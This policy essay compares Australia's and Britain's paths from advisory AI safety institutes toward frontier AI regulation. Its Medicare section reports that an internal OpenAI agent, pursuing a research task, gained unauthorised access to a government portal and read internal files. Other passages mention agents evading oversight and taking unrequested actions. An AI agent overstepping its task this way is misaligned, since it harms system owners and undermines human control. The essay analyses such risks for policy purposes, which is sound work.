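Someone must also decide how much danger to tolerate, which testing cannot settle. Two scientists can agree that a model gives a novice a 2% better chance of making a pathogen and disagree about whether that is acceptable. The Commons committee is right to want an accountable minister or regulator to make that judgement. ControlAI would leave it to a board inside the institute, advised by scientists, which formally separates advising from deciding but keeps both in one organisation.

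On balance, support suits the UK better than conversion, provided that the enforcer has some technical staff of its own. The CMA hires outside specialists for narrow questions, but Hayter stressed that it also needs staff who can engage with the specialists' advice. British governments have given regulators little money to build this expertise in AI. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute counted £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI, against £400 million for the AI institute up to the end of the decade. An enforcer with so little funding would have to take the AI institute's advice on trust, and would struggle to defend it against a company's own experts.

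## Australia's move from an institute without binding rules to a proposed regulator

Within a year, Australia went from relying on an advisory institute to announcing a regulator that could penalise AI developers. This appears to fit the option argument, since the state waited, learned something and then decided to act. The institute deserves credit only if its work helped the government decide or will help the regulator do its job.

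### The guardrails of 2024

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, published a proposals paper with ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies that developed or used such AI would have had to publish an accountability process, manage risks, protect their systems and data, test models and monitor them after release, and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved in a decision, let them challenge the outcome, share information with other companies in the supply chain, keep records, and undergo conformity assessments to certify that their systems complied.

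Under the paper's definition, a use of AI could be high-risk because of its likely effect on people's rights, health, safety or legal position, as with software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model could also be high-risk if it was so capable that nobody could foresee all its uses. Including such models would have brought frontier developers under the law.

Husic left open how to legislate. The government could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework act for existing regulators to apply, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy. A Senate committee recommended the single act in November 2024. By the end of that year, Australia had a detailed list of duties but had not decided who would enforce them.

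Officials in other fields had begun to take the guardrails into account. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published by the medicines regulator, the TGA, concluded that the health legislation it examined would probably need only minor changes, and that economy-wide safeguards such as the guardrails might help where there were gaps. In the later argument over a general AI law, opponents could cite the first finding and supporters the second.

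### The institute and the National AI Plan

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million (about £15 million), less than a quarter of what the UK institute spends in a year. In a launch statement quoted in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, the minister described the institute as "the government's hub of AI safety expertise". Its role was purely advisory, despite the article's headline.

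Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, came close to arguing that an advisory institute preserves the option to regulate. According to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, he said the institute would be key to identifying areas for greater AI regulation, and would "help identify future risks, enabling the government to respond". He presented the institute as a way to find out which rules the country needed, rather than as a source of staff and methods for a future regulator.

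The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government promised businesses certainty and said it was "continuing to update and introduce targeted laws where needed". It would deal with harms as they emerged, largely through existing laws.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had supplied much of the reasoning. In an interim report in August 2025, it argued that many harms from AI were familiar and that existing law already covered them. It said regulators should first review their own laws for gaps, and the government should make AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, so it thought deterring investment could be costly. It recommended pausing the guardrails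 until the reviews were complete.

The difference between pausing and dropping the guardrails matters for the option argument. Under the commission's proposal, the government would have waited for specific information and had a natural time to decide when the reviews ended, which fits the theory of option value well. The plan's looser wording, "where needed", leaves ministers to decide what counts as a need, and targeted laws are an alternative to general guardrails rather than a later version of them. The government repeated this position in April 2026 in the *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), where it relied on adapting existing laws, the new institute and international engagement to keep Australians safe. By then the committee had been waiting 17 months for a reply.

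On this evidence, the government dropped its detailed guardrails proposal as a package but kept a general intention to legislate on particular harms. It could still make a new proposal.

Critics objected to the reliance on piecemeal reform. Husic, who had lost his cabinet post in May 2025, argued for a single AI act because the government would otherwise have to address problems one at a time. Reviews of consumer, privacy or health law were also unlikely to cover the training and testing of frontier models. Those laws mostly govern what people and companies do with AI in Australia, and frontier developers train and test their models abroad, often months before anyone can buy them.

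### The institute's first year

The institute was meant to be the government's main source of expertise. By February 2026 the government had scrapped a separate AI advisory body it had promised, according to *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson describes the body as a way to help government agencies adopt AI, so it would not have done the institute's testing. But scrapping it left fewer outside experts with a formal route to ministers.

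Charlton said in July that the institute had become fully operational earlier in the year, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on an independent MP's website. But on 22 July, almost eight months after the launch, Fraser (2026), a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, still described the appointment of the institute's general manager as recent.

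In a joint statement that month, published by the Attorney-General's Department, ministers reported that the institute had started safety testing of frontier AI systems and formed research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, including on alignment. It had also completed a project with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on the risks from interactions between AI agents. The resulting report was the institute's first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The report offers organisations a framework for managing agents that interact with other companies' agents.

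This is a reasonable start for a small organisation, but the government had paid outsiders to write the only publication. An institute can build expertise by commissioning research, since its staff have to specify the work and judge the result. But they learn less about testing models than they would by running the tests themselves, and much of the knowledge stays with the contractor. By mid-2026, the Australian institute had had little time to acquire what the option argument's first premise requires.

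### A change of direction in July

The government began to favour regulation before it knew about any breach. On 10 July Charlton indicated that ministers were considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. Five days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised mandatory national standards in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026). He aimed to bring a bill to parliament early in 2027.

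The standards Albanese described were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Artists, writers and journalists would keep control over the use of their work to train AI. He added that the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk. SBS described the announcement as a shift away from a light-touch approach, but also reported pressure for more decisive action on AI's dangers.

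Albanese justified acting quickly with a version of Collingridge's dilemma. "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want", he said, and he asked his audience to imagine that the world had limited social media a decade earlier. He was talking mainly about buildings, which are hard to move once companies have connected them to the grid, but his argument applies to waiting in general, including his government's earlier decision to wait on the guardrails.

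Albanese also saw Australia's bargaining position differently from how Jonathan Reynolds later saw Britain's. He said Australia could "set the terms" because AI companies need land and energy. The companies have some bargaining power too. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic signed a memorandum with the government in April 2026 to explore local operations, and later warned that its investments depended on clarity over copyright. But a country that hosts part of a developer's infrastructure has more bargaining power than one that can offer only customers.

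In the speech, Albanese said an Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the new standards. He went through the work of about ten ministers and cited the coordinated approach to genetics in the 1990s, the field in which Australia had gone from an advisory committee to a regulator. He did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

Ministers then published a list of AI safety priorities, including a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, workplace safety and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. Fraser complained that most of these were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. If he is right, the government had been slow to fulfil its promise to make targeted laws where needed. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records that Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial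 Intelligence on 20 August.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal run by the agency Services Australia.

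The agent got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’* (2026) described the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking into a government website.

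OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message during their daily check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email, and three months after the breach.

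The government made the incident public later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

OpenAI treated an AI agent's break-in to a government system as an ordinary software flaw and reported it through the usual channel for such flaws, not to the Australian institute. This is some evidence against the claim that an institute builds working relationships with developers, since a company used to dealing with the institute might have been expected to contact it. The choice has an innocent explanation, because security researchers normally report a vulnerability to whoever owns the system. But it also means that OpenAI's team either did not think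 of the institute or did not think it needed to know.

### The rapid review and the proposed regulator

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review of the government's readiness for such incidents. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* named the AI Safety Institute as one of four collaborators, along with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The review was to cover reporting duties, information sharing between agencies, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter AI companies from causing such incidents. Its findings were also to inform the national AI standards that Albanese had promised in July.

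The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* made 18 recommendations. The reviewers criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure, though they called the company's later cooperation constructive. They wanted the government to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves without anyone directing it to. They argued that because the market rewards companies for building capable systems quickly, "regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety".

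They also found that the government's incident procedures worked for malicious attacks but gave officials no ready way to identify something new. Officials were unsure whether the breach was novel, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. An AI institute should be able to help here. Its specialists might have recognised within hours that an agent acting without instructions was a different kind of problem from a hacker, but nobody told them for nine days. The government could fix this without legislation by adding the institute to the list of people to call.

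Albanese published the recommendations on 10 November, accepted all 18 and announced the new regulator. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Parliament would establish the regulator by law, and the regulator could impose significant penalties on frontier companies that broke the rules. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties. The table compares them with the closest of the 2024 guardrails.

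| Duty announced in November 2026 | Nearest guardrail from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls through development and deployment | Protect AI systems and manage data |
| Identify and mitigate major risks from models | Run a risk management process |
| Notify the government of cybersecurity incidents | None |
| Allow independent assessment of models | Test models, and undergo conformity assessments |
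| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Publish an accountability process |
| Respond to changes in standards and rules | None |

The new proposals apply only to developers of the most advanced models, whereas the earlier guardrails would also have covered employers, banks and hospitals that used AI in high-risk ways. The new proposals also omit the duties to inform people about automated decisions and let them challenge the outcome.

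So's claim that the government "has established" the regulator is premature. The duties are to be part of the standards bill that Albanese promised in July, and no bill had reached parliament by the start of December. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government gave no date for introducing it, while Information Age expects legislation in 2027. Australia has gone further than Britain by announcing that it will use its option to regulate, but it has not yet done so.

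The first reactions from industry do not suggest that developers will withdraw. OpenAI, which is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, said it would work with the government on drafting the law. A company can help to draft a law and still try to weaken it, so this is limited evidence. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing power used to train models, and named copyright licensing as the main barrier. The rapid review similarly recommended encouraging developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia so that the government would have more influence over them.

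### What the institute contributed

The clearest evidence of the institute's involvement is its work on the rapid review, which recommended incident reporting. Albanese then included incident reporting among the duties. The institute may well have improved that advice, but four bodies collaborated on the review under PM&C's leadership, and its executive summary does not name the institute or credit any particular idea to it.

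The institute had no part in the first days of the response because it did not know about the breach. Services Australia's cybersecurity team validated the report and began repairing the portal. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on the wider problem. These bodies had years of experience with intrusions, and a small institute could not have replaced them.

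Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the Office of AI would draft the new standards. The institute could have advised that office informally, and in a small government the two very likely spoke. But there is no public record of the institute supplying a test result, a threshold or a draft duty that ended up in the proposals.

It is also unclear what will happen to the institute. Xinhua, So and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) all describe the regulator as a new body and give the institute no role in it. The government could still merge the two or have the institute advise the regulator. An advisory role would fit the proposals best, because the duty to allow independent assessment requires competent assessors and the institute has already begun to test frontier models. It would then examine models that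 developers were legally required to make available.

If the regulator instead hires its own testers or relies on private ones, the institute will have passed on very little. The choice of testers will be better evidence about the third premise of the option argument than anything that has happened in Australia so far. Ideally, ministers would make it before setting the regulator's budget. The institute's A$29.9 million was for an advisory body, and assessing every frontier company's models to a standard that could support a penalty would cost more.

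### Why the government changed its mind

Institutional readiness is the explanation that would most help the option argument. It holds that the government waited until it understood the risks and then regulated with the institute's help. The timing counts against this, because Charlton was already talking about new powers in July, when the institute had only just appointed a general manager and had published nothing. Albanese did not credit the institute either when Sarah Ferguson asked him in a television interview what was driving the switch to more central control of AI. According to the transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Television interview*), he replied that the choice was between letting the change take its course and shaping it. This was a political argument, and he cited no new finding about what models could do.

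The shock of the June incident explains more. The government had spent 15 months on the guardrails, from the proposals paper to the National AI Plan, without introducing a bill. It completed a review and announced a regulator about seven weeks after the Medicare breach became public. The proposed duties also fit the incident. Companies would have to notify the government of incidents, which OpenAI had done late. They would also need security controls during development as well as after release, and the agent in the June incident was an internal model. Albanese said the incident "can't be allowed to happen again", and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the package as the government's response to it.

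The breach cannot explain the government's turn in July, because the government did not yet know about it. Without the breach, Australia would probably still have had an AI bill in 2027, but one about energy, water and copyright, perhaps with some weaker safety rules. The breach seems to have moved frontier safety from a subject under consideration to a set of duties with penalties. The existing bill made those duties easier to introduce.

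The 2024 work may also have helped the government move faster, because four of the six duties resemble guardrails on which officials had already consulted. The EU's AI Act is another possible source for these four duties. It already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, mitigate serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These requirements match the new Australian duties at least as closely as the guardrails do, and they include the incident reporting that the guardrails lacked. Albanese had said in July that Australia could learn from what other countries were doing, and the rapid review has a section on international approaches, so officials may have drawn on both the guardrails and the Act.

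The incident therefore best explains the timing and the most distinctive duties, while earlier political concern about AI explains why legislation was already on the way. Without the institute, PM&C could still have run the review, the Office of AI could have drafted the standards and Albanese could have announced the same six duties. In the terms of the worked example, the events of 2026 raised the government's willingness to regulate, and the institute had little to do with that. Its contribution to readiness is still untested, and its value may not appear until a regulator has to judge a model.

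### If the guardrails had become law

It is doubtful that the guardrails would have prevented the breach, although the government's critics could argue that abandoning them led to it. For one thing, the guardrails might not have been in force when it happened. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect about 13 months after the assembly passed it. With the same interval, Australia's parliament would have had to pass a guardrails act by May 2025, eight months after the proposals paper and in the month of a federal election.

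Even a law in force by June 2026 might not have covered the agent. The guardrails would have applied to advanced general-purpose models, but OpenAI was running an unreleased model outside its public products. An Australian regulator would have needed authority over a foreign company's internal training and testing. The November proposals address this more directly by covering every stage of development, at least for companies that operate in Australia. Duties on AI developers also would not have fixed the security flaw in the portal, which a human attacker could have found too.

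A law could have brought an earlier warning, although none of the ten guardrails required companies to notify the government of incidents. If parliament had added a duty to do so within three days of identifying an incident, the government would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September, because OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. If the notice had gone to a regulator with staff on duty, senior officials would also have avoided a further nine-day delay and known about five weeks sooner. They would still have learned nothing for the first eight weeks, because OpenAI had not yet identified the breach. A duty to monitor agents during testing might have shortened that period, and would probably have helped more than the deadline.

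The five-week delay did little harm in this case because the agent apparently took no personal information. The breach is therefore weak evidence against the fifth premise, that waiting does not do too much harm, but it is more useful for judging the harm a longer wait could do. The reviewers expect more incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed comparable ones outside Australia. If, before the new law took effect, an agent broke into a system holding patients' records, its developer would still have no duty under an Australian AI law to tell anyone.

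## The United Kingdom's unfulfilled plans to legislate for its institute

Australia announced a regulator within a year of announcing its institute. The UK opened its institute two years before Australia did. Labour has been promising a law on frontier AI since 2024, but none had passed by early December 2026. Most of the promises concerned powers over developers, and only one also included a statutory footing for the institute.

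### The promises of 2024

The Conservative government that founded the institute did not plan to legislate soon. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, it said that every country would eventually need AI laws, once the risks were better understood. This is close to the option argument, but the government did not say how to tell when that understanding was good enough.

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks after the election, the new government said in the King's Speech, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those companies. Both commitments were to create powers to regulate, not to give the institute a legal basis. None of the roughly 40 bills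 announced with the speech was an AI bill.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, went further at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. He said that a law the following year would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Sixteen companies had signed the main set of commitments in Seoul that May. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

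Kyle's plan included both independence for the institute and legal powers over AI companies, but making the institute independent would not necessarily have given it those powers. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own limits. If those commitments became law, somebody would have to decide whether a company had set its limits too high or exceeded them. Independence would have helped the institute give an honest opinion on that, but the act would still have had to name an enforcer.

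### Delays and written answers in 2025

Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, according to the Guardian. By February 2025 they did not expect to publish it before the summer, because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

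In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle had replaced the short bill with a "comprehensive" one that would also deal with copyright. The short bill would have required companies to hand over their models for the institute to test, which would have turned voluntary access into a legal duty. Adding copyright made a quick law less likely, because the House of Lords had just spent months fighting the government over the use of artists' work to train AI. A new parliamentary session opened in May 2026, but the comprehensive bill had not appeared by December.

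In July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute any powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied without mentioning the institute. She said that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October, a peer asked about binding functions for the institute. Baroness Lloyd gave the same view of regulation, but she also described the institute's research and said the government was "committed to ensuring the UK is prepared" for the changes AI would bring.

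Neither minister offered the institute a statutory footing or powers, but they did not rule them out. Both referred to "most AI systems", although the questions were about a body that works on the most advanced ones. A financial regulator can supervise a bank's use of a chatbot, but the institute often tests a model before any bank can buy it. The manifesto had promised rules for a handful of developers, but by the end of 2025, ministers who were asked about those rules described the arrangements for everyone else.

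### A new prime minister and a new home for the institute

In 2026 Keir Starmer's government worked on making it compulsory to test AI models before release. This would have revived the main power in Kyle's short bill, but the work lapsed. In July Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the institute was part of.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, seems to have taken over the institute. It announced Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair in September and issued the October statement on AI policy. The abolished department's work on innovation and science went to the business department, and the minister for cyber security now sits in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

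Legislation would not have stopped Burnham from reorganising his government, but it would have given the institute duties that no reorganisation could change. The move may still have increased the institute's influence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in his October speech that Burnham had given him "a seat at the cabinet table". His written statement describes an AI Taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. An institute near the centre of government can warn the prime minister quickly, but the prime minister can also redirect it more easily.

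### Alex Sobel's proposals

While the promised AI bill did not appear, people who wanted AI legislation turned mainly to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It updates 2018 rules on the security of computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and health care. The campaign group PauseAI UK, among others, sent evidence to MPs in February 2026.

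Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding to the bill what Computer Weekly calls a "kill switch", which would have let ministers shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. His amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), covered emergencies in which an AI system at a data centre helped to compromise an important network, whether or not a person was directing it. The bill left the Commons in June. In November the Commons business committee still listed the lack of powers to halt deployment as a gap in British law.

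Peers could not tell whether the bill applied to AI models. In August Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. They explained in a note in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that they wanted to find out whether the definition already included generative models and AI agents.

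On 8 September Sobel presented a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* by ControlAI, the campaign group that backed his earlier amendment, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control the work leading to it. Most frontier developers are American, but a ban would have some effect in Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

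Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without the government's help, which this one did not get. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. At about the same time, financial regulators in several countries issued warnings about frontier AI. Pinsent Masons notes that the warnings followed disclosures by AI companies and the institute about models taking increasingly sophisticated actions nobody had asked for.

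Six weeks after answering Sobel, the government proposed a clause of its own, though its answer could easily have been another way of putting him off.

### The October package

Narayan announced a package of AI measures on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that the institute could again test American models before release. Much of the package needed no legislation. The government would use frontier models to look for weaknesses in more of its own systems. Pilots had already found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. The National Cyber Security Centre, DCMS and the institute would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

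On legislation, Narayan told parliament only that the government was considering how the cyber bill could better address AI-related cyber risks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Narayan mentioned reporting near misses, reducing the risk from AI across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. He promised to consider proposals with technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". The reference to operators suggests duties for hospitals and utilities at least as much as for AI developers.

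*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports industry's first reactions, which were not especially hostile. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wanted ministers to consider kill switches, as Sobel had. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, warned against heavy-handed regulation but said the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". She also thought reporting would achieve little unless somebody monitored the agents as they ran.

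### What the clause would do

The government tabled the clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith, the critic who thinks the clause gives ministers very broad discretion, instead emphasises inspections, compulsory testing and sanctions for AI companies anywhere in the world.

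Both accounts may be right. To establish why an agent attacked a hospital's network, investigators need records from its developer and perhaps a chance to test the model. A power to obtain these would help investigators learn from accidents, but ministers could also use it to supervise developers more generally. How far ministers could go would depend on the limits in the clause and in the secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an act.

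As introduced in 2025, the bill already let a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier if the company directly supplied a provider of an essential service and relied on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems also had to be capable of disrupting the essential service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. A developer that sells an electricity company direct access to its model might meet these conditions. If the electricity company gets the same model through a cloud provider, the cloud provider is the more obvious supplier.

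Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model could be a critical supplier too. That is doubtful under the conditions in the bill as introduced, because the developer may not be supplying anything to an energy company that has downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers. The government would need wider conditions to cover such developers reliably.

Under the bill's general reporting rules, as summarised in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a regulated organisation must send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also report some incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. But an organisation cannot report an attack it has not noticed. Services Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. A reporting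 duty on developers could cover such cases.

The institute's role is modest so far. Narayan's statement gives it a part in planning the response to incidents but proposes no legal basis or powers for it. Sector regulators, such as Ofgem for energy, enforce the existing cyber rules. If the new clause follows that pattern, several regulators with few AI specialists will need technical advice from the same institute. This would resemble the arrangement in South Korea, except that the law there provides for the institute.

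None of this was in force by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made changes of its own, which the Lords were due to examine on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. A bill becomes law only after both houses agree on the text and it receives Royal Assent. Even then, the government would have to consult industry and make regulations for the AI measures, according to Telecompaper.

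### Why the promised law did not appear

The table lists what ministers have offered since Labour took office. The short bill has its own row because the Guardian's description of it was more specific than Kyle's speech.

| Proposal | Statutory footing for the institute | Powers over developers | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto and King's Speech, July 2024 | No | Yes | No AI bill |
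| Kyle's plan, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not introduced |
| Short bill, described in June 2025 | Not reported | Yes, to obtain models for testing | Dropped for a wider bill, which has not appeared |
| Written answers, July and October 2025 | No | No | No commitment |
| Starmer's compulsory testing, 2026 | Not reported | Yes | Lapsed |
| Cyber bill clause, October 2026 | Not reported | Yes, through essential services | Bill still in parliament |

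A change of government explains little of this. The 2024 election made a law more likely by replacing a government that wanted to wait with one that had promised to act. The change of prime minister in 2026 may have helped end work on compulsory testing. But the crucial delays came in the first half of 2025, when Labour had a large majority and the minister who had promised the bill was still in charge of it.

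A shortage of parliamentary time is a better explanation for the lack of a separate AI act. The cyber bill was still unfinished more than a year after its introduction, despite the government's full support. But ministers could have started without a separate act. Sobel offered them an AI amendment during the cyber bill's seven months in the Commons, but they waited until its last stages in the Lords to propose their own. They went from publicly "considering" the idea to tabling a clause in a week, though officials had probably begun drafting it earlier.

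Growth policy probably mattered more. In 2025 ministers presented AI chiefly as a source of growth, and a law aimed at a handful of developers would have burdened companies whose investment they wanted. They still restricted technology companies in other ways. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have announced a social media ban for under-16s. Those measures have identifiable victims and anxious parents behind them, whereas most of the people a frontier AI law would protect don't know that they would benefit from it.

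American pressure is hard to separate from growth policy, because ministers courting American companies also had reason to avoid a dispute with Washington. The Guardian's reporting from February 2025 is fairly direct evidence that American pressure delayed the bill. Britain still faced that pressure in October 2026, when it tabled the clause about a week after regaining early access to American models. That would have been an odd time to do it if fear of the United States had been decisive. The recent incidents involving AI agents had probably made inaction harder to defend. Jonathan Reynolds's warning in December about losing access shows that the fear persisted.

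Most likely, growth policy and the government's wish to avoid trouble with the United States stopped the bill in 2025, and a crowded timetable and changes of minister made it easy to keep putting off. How much each factor mattered is uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources and the order of events.

### What the delay means for the option argument

Lack of expertise does not seem to have been the obstacle. The short bill would have required companies to submit models to an institute that was already testing them, so this law needed no new body of experts. In the worked example's terms, Britain had a good deal of readiness but not enough willingness. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that the state will use what the institute has built when the need arises.

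A defender of the premise could reply that legislation was not yet needed. The Conservatives could have said this in 2024, but Labour would find it harder, because its manifesto treated the most powerful models as a reason to legislate immediately. Labour could argue that it changed its mind as it learned more, and waiting only benefits a government that is willing to do that. But the reported reasons for the delay were relations with Washington, investment and copyright, not a finding by the institute that the risks were smaller than Labour had thought.

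A better defence of the delay is that a law drafted in 2024 would probably have concentrated on testing large language models before release. By autumn 2026 the government also had to worry about agents that attacked real organisations during development and testing, when a model might be months from release or never reach the public. The October package deals with near misses and loss of control, which suggests that ministers learned something in the meantime.

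This shows that waiting had some value, but not that it was better than legislating. Parliament could have passed the testing duty in 2025 and added incident reporting in 2026. A short act would also have given the institute a legal claim to the models that American officials withheld in September, although an export ban could still have defeated that claim. In the worked example, a state with a readiness of 0.9 needs a willingness above about 0.72 before waiting is better than passing a law it could easily repeal. Britain's record is not enough to calculate its willingness, but the government repeatedly put off its own promise to legislate, so there is little reason to assume a value that high.

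### Whether the clause uses the option

Britain had not exercised its option to regulate by early December, because the clause had not become law or been used. The clause is still more than another promise, because the government put legal text before parliament, which it had not done with any of its earlier plans for frontier AI.

If the bill passes, ministers will hold an enabling power to make regulations, which Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend. The bill would replace Britain's present option to regulate with one that is easier to use.

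The United Kingdom will have partly exercised its option to regulate when regulations made under the power impose duties on developers and a regulator enforces them. Passing the act could make this less politically urgent, since ministers could answer critics by pointing to their unused powers. A published timetable for the consultation and draft regulations would make that answer harder to give, and the institute's staff could begin work on the technical definitions before Royal Assent.

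Even full use of the power would leave most of the 2024 promise unfulfilled, because the bill protects the computer systems behind essential services. Suppose an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. That danger could exist without any hospital or power station using the model, or any network being attacked. A cyber security law is therefore poorly suited to stopping the release, even if its wording covers the developer because of some other customer. The Labour manifesto's "binding regulation" would have applied to the developer because its model was powerful, regardless of who used it.

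## Whether having an institute makes a law more or less likely

Britain has one of the best-equipped AI institutes in the world and no frontier AI law. The institute may or may not be one of the reasons there is no law. In the worked example, founding an institute made timely regulation less likely only if it cut the government's willingness to regulate by more than half. Willingness is harder to observe than staff numbers or tests, and much of the evidence is what ministers say when asked for a law.

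### Citing the institute instead of legislating

Ministers can cite an institute's work when MPs question whether existing measures are enough. Westminster Brief reproduces a Commons exchange from 2026 in which Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did this more than once. When an MP suggested that relying on voluntary commitments through the institute was not enough, Narayan cited existing rules at the point of use, a new power over chatbots, and the institute's work. Another MP asked whether the government would change the cyber bill, since frontier models had become so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Narayan first praised the institute, which had examined Anthropic's Mythos model before its release, and then said the government would keep the matter under review.

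But when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked him directly where the AI bill was, Narayan said the government had delivered 75% of its plan for AI and growth, and did not mention the institute. The government also later amended the cyber bill that October, so his earlier answer had not settled the question.

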